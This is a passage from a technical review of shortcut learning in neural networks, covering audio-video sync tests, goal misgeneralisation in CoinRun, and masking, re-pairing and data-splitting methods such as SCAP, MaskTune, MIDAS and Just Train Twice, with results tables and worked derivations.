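Qwen3-Omni's results show why the original videos are a poor test. It correctly classified all of them as synchronised, but it gave the same answer for 98% of the videos whose sound the researchers had shifted. Gemini's small drop in accuracy on this question isn't a sign of skill either, because it was right only about half the time on the original videos.

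The muted videos give the clearest result. Silence is easy to detect, yet five of the six models described a sound that matched the picture for more than 80% of the silent clips. The models seldom made the opposite error, in which they reported that a sound was absent when it was present.

After further training on altered videos, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose from 34.3% to 83.1% on the synchronisation questions and from 36.8% to 56.4% on a separate synchronisation test. Training on timing barely helped with muted or swapped sound until Wen and colleagues added examples of those too, so the timing examples alone had not taught the model to use the audio in general.

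### CoinRun and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple computer game in which a character runs from left to right, jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters. The network that controls the character, called the agent, learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent is rewarded only for touching a coin, which in the ordinary game is always at the far right, where the level ends.

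Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They sometimes touched the coin, but largely by accident.

In training, the coin and the end of the level match one to one because every level has one coin, placed at its end. An agent that aimed to touch the coin would therefore earn the same reward in every training run as one that aimed to reach the end.

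Here, the shortcut determines the goal the agent pursues over a long series of actions, not just how a model labels a picture. The agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from incompetence by counting levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from levels in which it missed the coin but still reached the end.

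The researchers also placed the coin at random positions in some training levels. The agents ignored the coin less often as the share of these levels increased.

"Goal" may not be the right word. An agent that had learned only to move right and avoid obstacles would behave in much the same way, without representing the end of the level. Every level runs from left to right, so moving right and reaching the end also match one to one, and telling them apart would require levels with a different layout. The difference hardly matters to someone who wanted the agent to get the coin. The robots that Fang and colleagues tested in 2026 failed in a similar way when they skilfully completed an old task that nobody had requested.

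### Whether larger models and broader training help

There is good evidence that newer models can often do the intended task. All eight language models in the study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis drew the right inference on almost every new sentence pair that contained no cues, and a model that relied only on MNLI's shortcuts would have failed on those pairs. Size also helped on ANLI, a harder benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 61.6%, compared with 51.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same data.

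The same two models provide some of the best evidence that increasing a model's size does not remove its sensitivity to cues. With nouns removed, the small model kept 68% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI and the large one kept 70%. A model can learn to use the premise and still be just as sensitive to cues such as the word "nobody".

Comparisons in other fields suggest the same, though they are less well controlled. On the generated pictures of Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 scored 42.6% with 11 billion parameters and 38.1% with 90 billion, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 scored nearly the same. In the video tests, the average drop was 80.7 points for the model with 9 billion parameters and 78.4 for the one with 311 billion. Those two models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison shows only that greater size doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid the drop.

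Broader training data has had mixed effects, and what a model learns from the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. Cooke and colleagues compared two versions of the same X-ray model and found that the one trained on several collections reacted more strongly to diseases it was not supposed to consider than the one trained only on NIH images. But Ark+, a large model also trained on many collections, reacted to such diseases the least of all the models they tested. It was also the most accurate on most of the diseases, although some of the test images came from collections it was trained on.

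Using a pretrained language model to guide an image network also helps more in some cases than in others. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this. The first matched the similarity between the network's features for different classes to the similarity between those classes' written descriptions. The second passed the features through a frozen part of the language model.

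| Test | No guidance | Descriptions | Frozen language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one colour tint per class | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

In the last test, most of the training photographs showed either blonde women or men with other hair colours. Guidance produced a large gain there, but it made almost no difference when each class had its own tint, so that tint and class matched one to one. The same kind of network scores about 95% on CIFAR-10 without tints. Information about how classes relate in language does little to stop a network from using a colour that identifies every class perfectly.

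### Fewer shortcuts or weaker tests

A higher score on a shortcut test can mean that a model relies less on the cue or that the test no longer measures what it used to. An older result from Li and colleagues shows the difference. They compared an image network trained only on ImageNet with one of the same design that was first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. Two of their tests are meant to reveal reliance on texture. One uses drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and the other uses photographs repainted by a computer.

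With the Instagram training, the accuracy lost on the renditions fell from 50.4 points to 19.8, but the loss on the repainted photographs rose from 62.6 to 67.3. If the network had just stopped relying on texture, both losses should have fallen. Instagram contains plenty of drawings, so the loss on the renditions probably fell because they were no longer so far outside the network's training distribution. The accuracy it lost when the background changed also nearly doubled, from 5.4 to 10.4 points.

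Larger models can also introduce new shortcuts. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) examines benchmarks that are meant to test vision but that models can partly answer without the images. On one of them, MMMU, models given no images scored higher as the size of their language component increased. A larger model has learned more facts, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, and so relies less on the picture. Its score on the full benchmark could therefore rise with no improvement in its vision.

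This did not happen on VSI-Bench, another benchmark in the study, whose shortcuts are patterns in the answers. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model can learn that only from similar questions, not from general knowledge. A blind score that stays flat as models grow therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a model trained on data from the same source could still exploit them.

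Background knowledge can also keep a test from showing whether a model uses the passage it is given. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, and the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. The questions' wording contained no clues that a simple classifier could use, so the models had probably learned the answers in training. Relying on that knowledge may be acceptable in a model that answers medical questions, but it is a failure in one that is supposed to report what a particular document contains.

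To show that a model has fewer shortcuts, researchers need to vary the cue while keeping the difficulty the same. The new sentence pairs come close to this, but the pairs without cues also have longer hypotheses, and a single volunteer checked most of them. The altered videos control the comparison better because only the sound changes. Recent models also did worst on these videos.

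## Masking parts of the input

If a cue matches the target in every training example, developers can mask (hide) the cue in some of them. When the robot at the red table cannot see the cloth, the rule "lift the cup where the cloth is red" does not apply, and the robot can lower its loss only by using the instruction. Masking supplies examples that the training set lacked, without new recordings.

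Suppose the developers hide the cloth in a random half of the demonstrations at the four tables. A robot that relies only on the cloth has 2 bits of uncertainty about the target in that half, or 1 bit on average across all the demonstrations. The instruction therefore adds an average of 1 bit of information, compared with 0 when the cloth is always visible. If the developers also hide the instruction in a random half, chosen independently, it adds only 0.5 bits, because the robot can read it in only half of the demonstrations where the cloth is hidden.

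### Masking in the two-cue model

Lin and colleagues work out the effect in their two-cue model, where the network predicts aZ + dD from a visual cue Z and an instruction D. With g = 4, ordinary training ends with a = 0.8 and d = 0.2. With masking, the network sees each cue with probability q, independently of the other. If q is 0.5, the network is equally likely to see both cues, only Z, only D, or neither.

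| What the network sees | Output as a multiple of the target | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | a + d | (a + d − 1)² |
| Only the visual cue | a | (a − 1)² |
| Only the instruction | d | (d − 1)² |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The first case calls for weights that sum to 1, while the second and third call for each weight to be 1, so training has to compromise. Gradient descent on the average loss gives

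rate of change of a = gq(1 − a − qd), and rate of change of d = q(1 − d − qa).

Masked training converges where both brackets are zero. For q = 0.5, this means a + 0.5d = 1 and d + 0.5a = 1, so both weights end at 2/3. The speed ratio g affects how quickly the weights converge but not their final values.

Lin and colleagues then continue training with full inputs. The weights now sum to 4/3, so the output is a third too large. Full-input training removes this excess in the ratio 4 to 1, which takes 4/15 from the visual weight and 1/15 from the instruction's:

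a = 2/3 − 4/15 = 0.4 and d = 2/3 − 1/15 = 0.6.

The visual cue's weight, which grew faster, now also shrinks faster. The conflict loss, 2a², falls from 1.28 to 0.32. With the visual cue reversed, the network outputs −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 times the right answer, which has the right sign but is much too small.

Any amount of masked training lowers the final weight on the visual cue, but the instruction ends up with the larger weight only if the masked stage is long enough. The stage may need to be long because, with these values, the slowest part of the error shrinks about 14 times more slowly under masking than the error does under full inputs.

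The same equations show what happens if the two cues are hidden at different rates. If the network sees the visual cue with probability v and the instruction with probability w, masked training ends at

a = (1 − w)/(1 − vw) and d = (1 − v)/(1 − vw).

The weight on each cue therefore depends on how often the other one is hidden.

| Hidden during masked training | a and d after masking | a and d after full inputs | Conflict loss |
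|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Each cue, 10% of the time | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Each cue, half the time | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Only the visual cue, half the time | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Only the instruction, half the time | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2.00 |

Hiding only the instruction makes the model rely entirely on the shortcut. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues' robot touched the requested object less often after they randomly removed instructions during training. Hiding only the visual cue eliminates the shortcut, but developers can do this only if they know what the cue is and can hide it without hiding anything the task requires.

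### Hiding a known cue

In image classification, the background is an obvious candidate for masking, because the task rarely needs it and software can separate it from the object. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aniraj and colleagues in which masking the background improved out-of-distribution performance. It adapts the idea to robots, where the relevant part of the picture depends on the instruction.

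Sun and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from a picture and an instruction, which regions matter. For the training data, annotators marked the relevant objects in the first frame of each recording, and software tracked them through the rest of the video. While fine-tuning a robot model, Sun and colleagues penalize any difference between the predicted regions and the regions the model attends to, rather than hiding the other regions. If part of the resulting weight update would work against improving the robot's movements, they remove that part. The robot does not use the small network after training.

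In simulation, with three to five irrelevant objects on the table, direct fine-tuning of π0.5 gave success rates of 46–61% on four tasks, including making coffee and threading. Adding the penalty raised them to 73–88%. Success rates also rose slightly without the irrelevant objects. The model's attention overlapped far better with regions that a human expert had marked, but the penalty trained it to do something close to that, so the success rates are better evidence.

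With this method, the cloth color would still match the target one to one at the four tables. The robot would learn to attend to the cup at the red table, but it could still use the red cloth to select the cup. Masking the cloth's pixels would remove that option.

Masking is also useful when part of the input already looks like the answer. In *MindAU*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to edit a photograph of a face so that it shows one of ten facial movements, such as raising the brows. The network should infer the movement from the person's EEG, but the edited face is nearly identical to the original, so copying the original gives a low loss. To prevent this, they hid the part of the face that the movement affects. They did this in 70% of the training examples at first and gradually reduced the share to 30%.

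| Training | Similarity to the person's face | Right movement, as judged by a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without masking | 90.45% | 5.02% |
| With masking | 75.33% | 27.71% |

Without masking, the network copied the photograph. It also scored better on a standard measure of image quality, so a developer who looked only at quality and likeness would have chosen the network that ignored the EEG. Even with masking, some outputs were almost copies. The classifier recognised the right movement in only 74.29% of the real target photographs, so 27.71% is a better result than it looks.

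The masks may have introduced another cue, because the hidden region depended on the movement. They hid the brows for three movements, the mouth for five, the eyes for one, and the nose for one. In training, a hidden nose therefore meant the answer was a wrinkled nose, whatever the EEG contained. This cue is absent when the network is in use, so learning to rely on it would have hurt performance. Hiding the same regions for every movement would have avoided the problem.

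### Hiding what the network already uses

The cue is often unknown, so *MaskTune* (Asgari, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses the trained network to find it. The method first trains a classifier in the usual way, then masks the features it relies on and fine-tunes it on the masked data for one epoch (a single pass through the data). It needs no labels for the shortcut. Asgari and colleagues report that it was effective on four image collections with known spurious correlations, including photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the trained network shifted its focus to the birds.

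In the two-cue model, this amounts to hiding the visual cue after ordinary training has ended with a weight of 0.8 on the visual cue and 0.2 on the instruction. The visual weight stays at 0.8 because the cue is hidden, while the instruction's weight grows towards 1. Once the instruction's weight passes 0.8, the network's output has the right sign when the cues conflict. The output on ordinary examples becomes too large, but this doesn't harm a classifier that only has to choose between two classes.

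The procedure cannot determine whether the feature it hides is the shortcut. If a network already recognised waterbirds by their webbed feet, masking the feet would push it to rely on the water in the background.

### Hiding random parts or a whole modality

Random masking requires no knowledge of the cue or of what the network has learned. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with several other measures. It trains one network with a loss that discourages overconfident answers, then trains a second to imitate the first while blocking a random share of the positions the second could attend to.

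On HANS, a test of inference on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. The first network alone reached 65.5%, so the second stage, which includes masking, added about five points. Results were more mixed on PAWS, where the model has to identify which similarly worded sentence pairs have the same meaning. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on pairs with the same meaning. The model had become less likely to treat shared words as shared meaning, even when that was correct. On pictures with misleading watermarks, the second stage made no real difference, with the full method scoring 80.4% and the first network alone 80.7%.

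Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of masking and got the best results with 20% of the tokens masked in text and 10% of the patches masked in images. With less masking, the model kept its strong shortcuts, and with more, it could not learn the real features well.

A developer can also hide one modality completely. In *LeavJEPA*, Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on unlabeled videos by requiring different versions of the same clip to have similar embeddings. If every version contains both sound and picture, the network can match them using only one. They therefore made some versions with only sound and others with only picture, and trained the network to embed these close to versions with both.

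To see what the network had learned, they trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to recognise 309 kinds of event.

| Partial versions of each clip | Training loss for matching versions | Accuracy of the simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only sound or only picture | 0.042 | 43.9% |
| One modality dropped at random, half the time | 0.060 | 38.1% |
| Both modalities, random parts masked | 0.018 | 23.1% |
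| Both modalities, nothing masked | 0.004 | 13.7% |

Training on sound alone gave 14.1%, so adding unmasked pictures brought no benefit. The network trained with unmasked pictures had a loss a tenth of the best network's, because matching the versions was easy. These are single runs, but the differences are large.

Hiding random parts of the input worked much less well here than hiding a whole modality, probably because sound and picture are each still recognisable with some parts missing. The network could keep matching clips using just one of them.

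### SCAP on simulated and real robots

SCAP, which Lin and colleagues published in November, masks random parts of both the image and the instruction. Their robot model has two parts, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters and a movement part with about 900 million. In the first stage of training, they freeze the vision-language model. For each example, they pool the image and instruction tokens, choose 30% at random and set their embeddings to zero. In the second stage, they train the whole model on complete inputs. Each stage lasts 100,000 steps, and the data are about 1.2 million recordings of real and simulated robots. They then fine-tune the model for each benchmark.

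The table compares SCAP with other ways of training the same model. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and RoboCasa-GR1 has 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The last two columns show results from a conflict test on four RoboCasa-GR1 tasks. The test changes the object or destination named in the instruction but keeps the scene the same.

| First stage, before full inputs | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa-GR1 | Real robot | Did the old task | Did the new task |
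|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.06% | 47.00% | 51.67% | 32.09% | 27.26% |
| Instructions only | 42.76% | 46.58% | 45.00% | 22.84% | 35.31% |
| Images only | 50.16% | 47.42% | 63.33% | 35.17% | 31.07% |
| Whole modalities dropped | 46.30% | 48.92% | 58.33% | 23.13% | 38.90% |
| 30% of tokens masked (SCAP) | 56.48% | 58.60% | 76.67% | 12.24% | 56.46% |

SCAP beat full-input training by 14.42 points on RoboTwin 2.0 and by 25 points on the real robot. The conflict test is the most direct evidence that SCAP weakened the shortcut. With SCAP, the robot did the requested task about twice as often as with full inputs alone, and the old task less than half as often. Greater skill cannot explain why it did the old task less often. With the original instructions, the SCAP robot succeeded more often than the one trained on full inputs alone (67.23% compared with 54.03%).

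The 14.42-point gain may overstate the effect of masking, because SCAP adds a stage that the full-input model seems not to have had. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a control with two full-input stages on the same data, and SCAP still did better. The gains also appeared in four robot model designs and in smaller versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, SCAP added 9.59 points with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model and 11.36 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. RoboTwin 2.0 scores were highest with 20% of tokens masked and RoboCasa-GR1 scores with 30%, and masking much more than 40% generally lowered both.

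The real-robot tasks used wooden blocks, for example placing an orange roof on either a red or a natural-wood base. The SCAP model completed 46 of its 60 attempts, and the full-input model completed 31 of 60. The demonstrations for these tasks included both instructions equally often, so the scene did not determine the task. SCAP therefore gave the robot a better starting point for learning from balanced data, but the experiment did not test whether masking would overcome an exact match between scene and task in the robot's final training data.

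### Why training on one modality can do lasting damage

Hiding a whole modality throughout the first stage would also stop one cue from crowding out the other. Lin and colleagues argue that this can permanently prevent a network from using the two together. Suppose a robot sees two cups and a plate, and is told to take either the cup that matches the plate's colour or the one that doesn't. Let C be +1 if the left cup matches and −1 if the right one does, and let H be +1 if the robot is told to take the matching cup and −1 otherwise. The robot should take the left cup if CH is +1 and the right cup if it is −1. Neither C nor H alone gives any information about which cup to take.

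In their model, the network's output for this target has two parts:

max(u, 0) × CH + √λ(b + u + c).

The first part is available only when the network sees both modalities. The number u acts as a gate that is open when u is positive and closed otherwise. The second part is an unwanted constant that depends on a trainable parameter b and two fixed parameters, λ and c, where c > 1. Training starts with b = 0 and u = 1, so the gate is open and u already has the right value.

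When the network receives only one modality, the first part is missing, and the network does best by bringing the constant to zero. Since b and u affect the constant equally, training lowers both by the same amount. Their sum has to fall by 1 + c, so u goes from 1 to 1 − (1 + c)/2. If c is 2, u ends at −0.5 and the gate is closed.

Restoring the full inputs does not reopen it. While u is negative, small changes in u leave max(u, 0) at zero, so the loss provides no gradient to raise u. What is left of the constant pushes u down further. The loss on this target never falls below ½, although the data contain the full relation between C, H and the answer. Alternating between images only and instructions only has the same result, because the network still never receives both together.

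Random masking leaves both cues visible some of the time, and those examples pull u back towards 1. If each cue is visible with probability q, the gate is certain to stay open when λ(1 + c)² is less than q². With c = 2 and λ = 1/64, this holds when q is above 3/8. Heavier masking therefore risks closing the gate here, whereas in the two-cue model it lowers the shortcut's final weight if the masked stage lasts long enough. This is a reason to expect moderate masking to work best, as it did in the experiments.

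The argument proves that lasting damage is possible but does not show that it is common. Lin and colleagues built the model so that the gate also feeds the unwanted constant, and they acknowledge that a different architecture, or a unit that still responds slightly to negative values, could prevent the damage. Training on full inputs from the start also keeps the gate open under a similar condition.

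Their experiments give the argument only weak support. Training first on images only, which should carry this risk, still led to better results than skipping that stage, on both simulated benchmarks and on the real robot. In the closest real test, the robot had to build two houses from coloured blocks, pairing roofs and walls of either the same colour or different colours. With different colours, SCAP succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the model that started with images only succeeded in 4. With the same colour, they succeeded in 6 and 7 respectively. One would expect this pattern if training on images alone had damaged the robot's ability to apply the instruction to the scene, but the number of attempts was small.

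### Cues that survive the mask

Random masking may fail to hide a cue that is spread over a large area. Suppose the coloured cloth fills ten image tokens and one word of the instruction names the object. If training masks 30% of the tokens at random, the word is missing from 30% of the examples, but all ten cloth tokens are missing from only about six in a million. SCAP also masks the image tokens after the vision encoder has processed the whole image, so the remaining tokens may contain information about the hidden regions.

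At the four tables, SCAP would therefore come close to hiding only the instruction, which makes the shortcut worse in the two-cue model. Yet SCAP made the robot follow instructions more often in the conflict test, so the two-cue model cannot fully explain its success. Masking may make the scene harder to read without removing it, which would reduce the advantage of the more available cue. Lin and colleagues say that their analysis of separate cues gives no exact guarantee for masked tokens. A developer who suspects a particular cue would do better to mask all of it at once.

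### Inputs that differ from those in use

Unmasked inputs are unfamiliar to a network trained on masked ones. This is why the two-cue model's output was a third too large after masked training. SCAP's second stage addresses this problem.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe another solution in *Correlation-Guided Flow Matching with Annealed Masking for Spatial Transcriptomics Generation*. Their network predicts the activity of many genes from a picture of tissue, starting from random values and refining them step by step. In training, its input is a mixture of random values and the true values, and near the last step it is almost entirely the true values. The network could then copy each gene's value without learning how genes depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues therefore hide more genes as the input gets closer to the true values, so that the network has to infer the hidden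 genes from the remaining ones.

Replacing the hidden values with zeros would make the inputs in training smaller on average than those in use. Instead, each gene has a placeholder value that the network learns along with its other weights. This lets the placeholders adapt to the kind of input that suits the network. Learned placeholders alone don't train the network to handle inputs with every gene visible, but light masking in the early steps gives it some training on nearly complete inputs.

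### When masking hides what the task needs

Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, found that the same kind of masking can help on one data set and hurt on another. They trained a contrastive model on text, sound and video. It matches each modality with each of the others, and a fused embedding of two modalities with the third. They suspected that the fusion part was passing on only the more useful of its two inputs, so they randomly masked some features before fusion.

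On MOSI, a collection of videos of people giving opinions, masking 30% of the features improved all nine kinds of search, raising the share with the right match in the top ten results by between 0.93 and 7.29 percentage points. Masking changed little on UR-FUNNY, a humour detection dataset, and worsened performance on MUStARD, a sarcasm dataset. Koutoupis and colleagues suggest that masking helps when the modalities share much of their information, and hurts when the model needs precise detail from each of them. Sarcasm may be such a case, since it can depend on a mismatch between the words and the tone of voice.

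The improvement on MOSI may not have come from removing a shortcut in the fusion part. Searches that start from a single modality do not use that part, yet they improved by an average of 4.1 points, as did searches that start from two. The encoders train together with the fusion part, so a better fusion part could have improved them indirectly. But masking also acts as a general regulariser, which could produce the same gain on a small data set without changing which modality the model relies on. A conflict test, with the sound from one video and the text from another, would help distinguish these explanations.

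## Splitting and re-pairing the training data

Splitting changes how developers pair, divide or order what the network learns from, but it leaves each input whole, whereas masking hides part of it. The term covers several procedures that either make a cue insufficient or expose it. Re-pairing gives the same input different targets. Dividing the examples isolates those on which the cue fails. Dividing the predictor makes a network learn several rules that all fit the data. Dividing the training into stages teaches each modality alone before combining them. Holding out whole trials of brain recordings is also a split, but it tests for a shortcut rather than preventing one.

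### New targets for the same input

In meta-learning, a network may recognise the task from the query and ignore the solved examples. To prevent this, Rajendran and colleagues change the targets at random, applying the same change to a task's solved examples and its queries. They call this meta-augmentation.

Suppose dogs have the label 0 and cats the label 1. Before each task, the developers toss a coin, and if it lands tails they swap the two labels throughout the task. A network that sees only a new picture of a dog (the query) is now right half the time, but with a single solved example it can tell whether the labels were swapped. If the developers swapped only the query's label, the network couldn't detect the swap from its input, and the swap would just add noise.

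In general, if ε is the random choice and Y′ the changed label of an input X, then

H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε),

provided that each value of ε gives the same input a different label. The coin adds 1 bit, which the network has to get from the solved examples. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating the pictures, adds nothing here because a rotated dog still has the label 0.

The researchers tested label shuffling on tasks with one solved example per class. MiniImagenet has five classes per task, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The robot-claw task asks whether an object in the claw is the right way round, so random guessing gives 50%.

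| Test and method | Fixed labels | Labels shuffled | Classes also regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MiniImagenet, matching networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| Robot claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

Matching networks serve as a control because they classify a picture by comparing it with the solved examples, so the order of the labels does not affect them. Shuffling the labels left their score unchanged but raised the score of MAML, which can ignore the solved examples, by 12.5 points. Regrouping the classes helped both methods, probably because it creates more varied tasks.

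Pan and colleagues point out that label shuffling does not work for regression, where the targets are numbers. Rajendran and colleagues instead add the same random number to every target in a task. In the rotation task, angles run from 0 to 10. If an object has turned by 3 in the solved example and by 8 in the query, and the random number is 4, the targets become 7 and 12, which wraps round to 2. A network that has memorized the object's standard position can still compute the original angles, 3 and 8, but it needs the solved example to find the 4.

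This also helps with unfamiliar objects, because errors in the network's estimate of their standard position cancel out. If the estimate for a new object is off by 1, the network computes the angles as 4 and 9. The solved example gives the first angle as 3, so the network subtracts 1 from both and correctly outputs 8.

In the experiment, random shifts lowered MAML's squared error on new objects from 3.74 to 2.34. Yin and colleagues had reported a larger error for MAML without their penalty. Part of that error came from weight decay, which Rajendran and colleagues removed.

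Meta-augmentation works only if the targets are arbitrary, as class labels are, so it would not help with the hypothetical prescription system.

### Swapped sounds and pictures

Hwang, Choi and Whang (2025) re-pair whole modalities in *MIDAS*. They first tested an ordinary network on Kinetics-Sounds, a collection of video clips showing 31 kinds of action. The network classified 65.5% of intact clips correctly. They then combined the picture from one clip with the sound from a clip of another class. The network's top two answers were the two correct classes in only 6.3% of cases, because it usually followed the sound.

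To fix this, they add these mismatched clips to the training data, with a target that blends the two classes. Separate classifiers for sound and picture determine the proportions. If the picture classifier gives the picture's class a probability of 0.9 and the sound classifier gives the sound's class 0.3, the target is 75% the picture's class and 25% the sound's. A network that uses only one modality cannot tell what the other class is.

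The full method first trains the separate classifiers for a while. It also gives more weight to the less confident modality and to swaps that are hard to notice.

| Data | Ordinary training | Swaps with blended targets | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds | 63.9% | 71.7% | 74.9% |
| CREMA-D (emotions, sound and video) | 60.3% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| UCF-101 (actions, video frames and motion) | 90.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
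| Food-101 (pictures and recipes) | 91.4% | 93.4% | 93.5% |

Most of the gain came without the extra weighting, but the swaps may not account for all of it. The separate classifiers share their encoders with the main network, so training them also trains each encoder to recognize the classes from its own modality. None of the experiments used these classifiers without the swaps.

Blended targets suit tasks in which both modalities should count. They would be wrong for the four tables with coloured cloths. If a picture of the red table comes with the instruction to lift the spoon, the right answer is the spoon, but a blended target would be half spoon and half cup. If the network only names the object, developers could swap the instructions between pictures and take the target from the new instruction. This would not be enough for a robot, which also needs to learn the movement, because no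 demonstration shows an arm reaching for the spoon at the red table.

### One scene with several instructions

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, supplied demonstrations of this kind in simulation. They created 59 new tasks in LIBERO scenes by changing the instruction but not the scene. The new instruction might name another object, another destination, the other of two bowls, or a different action. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the 40 original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 attempts.

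They then used scripted controllers to record demonstrations of some new tasks and fine-tuned π0.5 on them.

| Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

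The abstract gives the first result as a rise from 0% to 90%, but the paper's results give 3.75% as the starting point. Either way, the rise is not evidence that the robot learned to follow instructions, because the fine-tuning data contained only one task. The scene and the task again matched exactly, so the robot could succeed by always doing the new task. Hou and Zhao also attribute this result to memorisation.

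The rise from 0% to 28% is more informative. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 10% to 60%, and if the tasks shared one scene, a robot that ignored the instruction and always did the same thing could not have completed all five. But with ten attempts per task, 28% is only 14 successes out of 50.

Hou and Zhao call the fall from 28% to 4% a dilution effect. One reason may be that choosing the task from the scene alone works for most of the larger training set. A robot that did the original task in every scene would be right on 40 of the 45 tasks. Another may be that the model trained less on the new tasks. Both models trained for 200,000 steps, but the larger set had about 2,000 demonstrations instead of 300, so each new demonstration came up roughly a seventh as often. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

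The model trained on 16 new tasks did worse than before training, even with about 150 demonstrations of each. According to Hou and Zhao, some of the 16 resembled original tasks that π0.5 could already do, and it lost that ability once the original tasks were no longer in the training data. They conclude that current models have fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When a model fails even at tasks it was trained on, the training itself may be at fault, and Hou and Zhao trained only a small set of added weights, eight examples at a time, on a single graphics card. In the real-robot tests by Fang and colleagues, two demonstrations of each task that π0.5 had trained on less were enough to improve it considerably.

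Adding new pairings for some tasks did little for the others. On all 59 new tasks, including those without training data, the models trained on 45 and 56 tasks scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% for the original π0.5. Their success on the original tasks fell to 89.5% and 85.5%.

### Finding the examples that break the match

Re-pairing requires developers to know which cue to separate from the target. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) describes a way to look for such cues automatically. Suppose a collection of photographs, divided into training and test parts, shows polar bears mostly in snow and Samoyeds, a white breed of dog, mostly on grass. If all the bears on grass are in the test part, a network can classify the training photographs perfectly by their backgrounds and then fail on the test photographs.

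The method starts from a random split and trains a classifier on the training part. A second network, the splitter, learns which test examples the classifier got right and moves examples like them to the training part. The researchers then train a new classifier from scratch and repeat this until the gap in performance between the two parts stops growing, usually within 50 rounds. The splitter has to keep about 75% of the examples in the training part and a similar mix of labels in both parts. Otherwise the classifier could fail simply because it had too few training examples or because all the bears were in the test part.

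On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the learned one. The low score alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. A classifier that is wrong on 20.6% of examples could score about 18% if nearly all its errors, whatever their cause, ended up in a test part holding a quarter of the data. Better evidence is that hypotheses with negation words were mostly contradictions in the training part but mostly not in the test part.

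*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a simpler method. It trains a first model normally, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. Suppose 75 of 10,000 demonstrations at the four tables break the match between cloth and instruction. A first model that relies on the cloth gets those 75 wrong. If each then counts 100 times, they make up 43% of the total weight, and a rule based on the cloth no longer fits the weighted data well. The method fails if the first model has memorised the exceptions, because it then gets them right and they receive no extra weight.

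Bao and Barzilay compared the two methods by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of class and cue where it does worst. They used their learned splits to form groups for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| Just Train Twice, no cue labels | 62.5% | 40.6% | 64.4% |
| Just Train Twice, cue labels for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
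| Learned split with group DRO, no cue labels | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| Group DRO with all cue labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice does not need cue labels for its training examples, but developers could not choose settings that worked without cue labels in the validation data. Learned splits achieved similar accuracy without any cue labels, but required training many classifiers. These splits can also reflect labelling errors rather than a shortcut. If the test part consists mostly of mislabelled examples, giving those examples more weight trains the network to memorise the errors.

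Neither method can remove an exact match. If every bear is in snow and every Samoyed is on grass, a classifier that uses the background is correct on both parts of any split that keeps both classes in the training part. Bao and Barzilay acknowledge that their method would not detect the background cue in this case. In Just Train Twice, a first model that has learned the background rule makes no errors. If it has learned the rule imperfectly, its errors are still examples that fit the rule, so giving them more weight does not favour the animal over the background.

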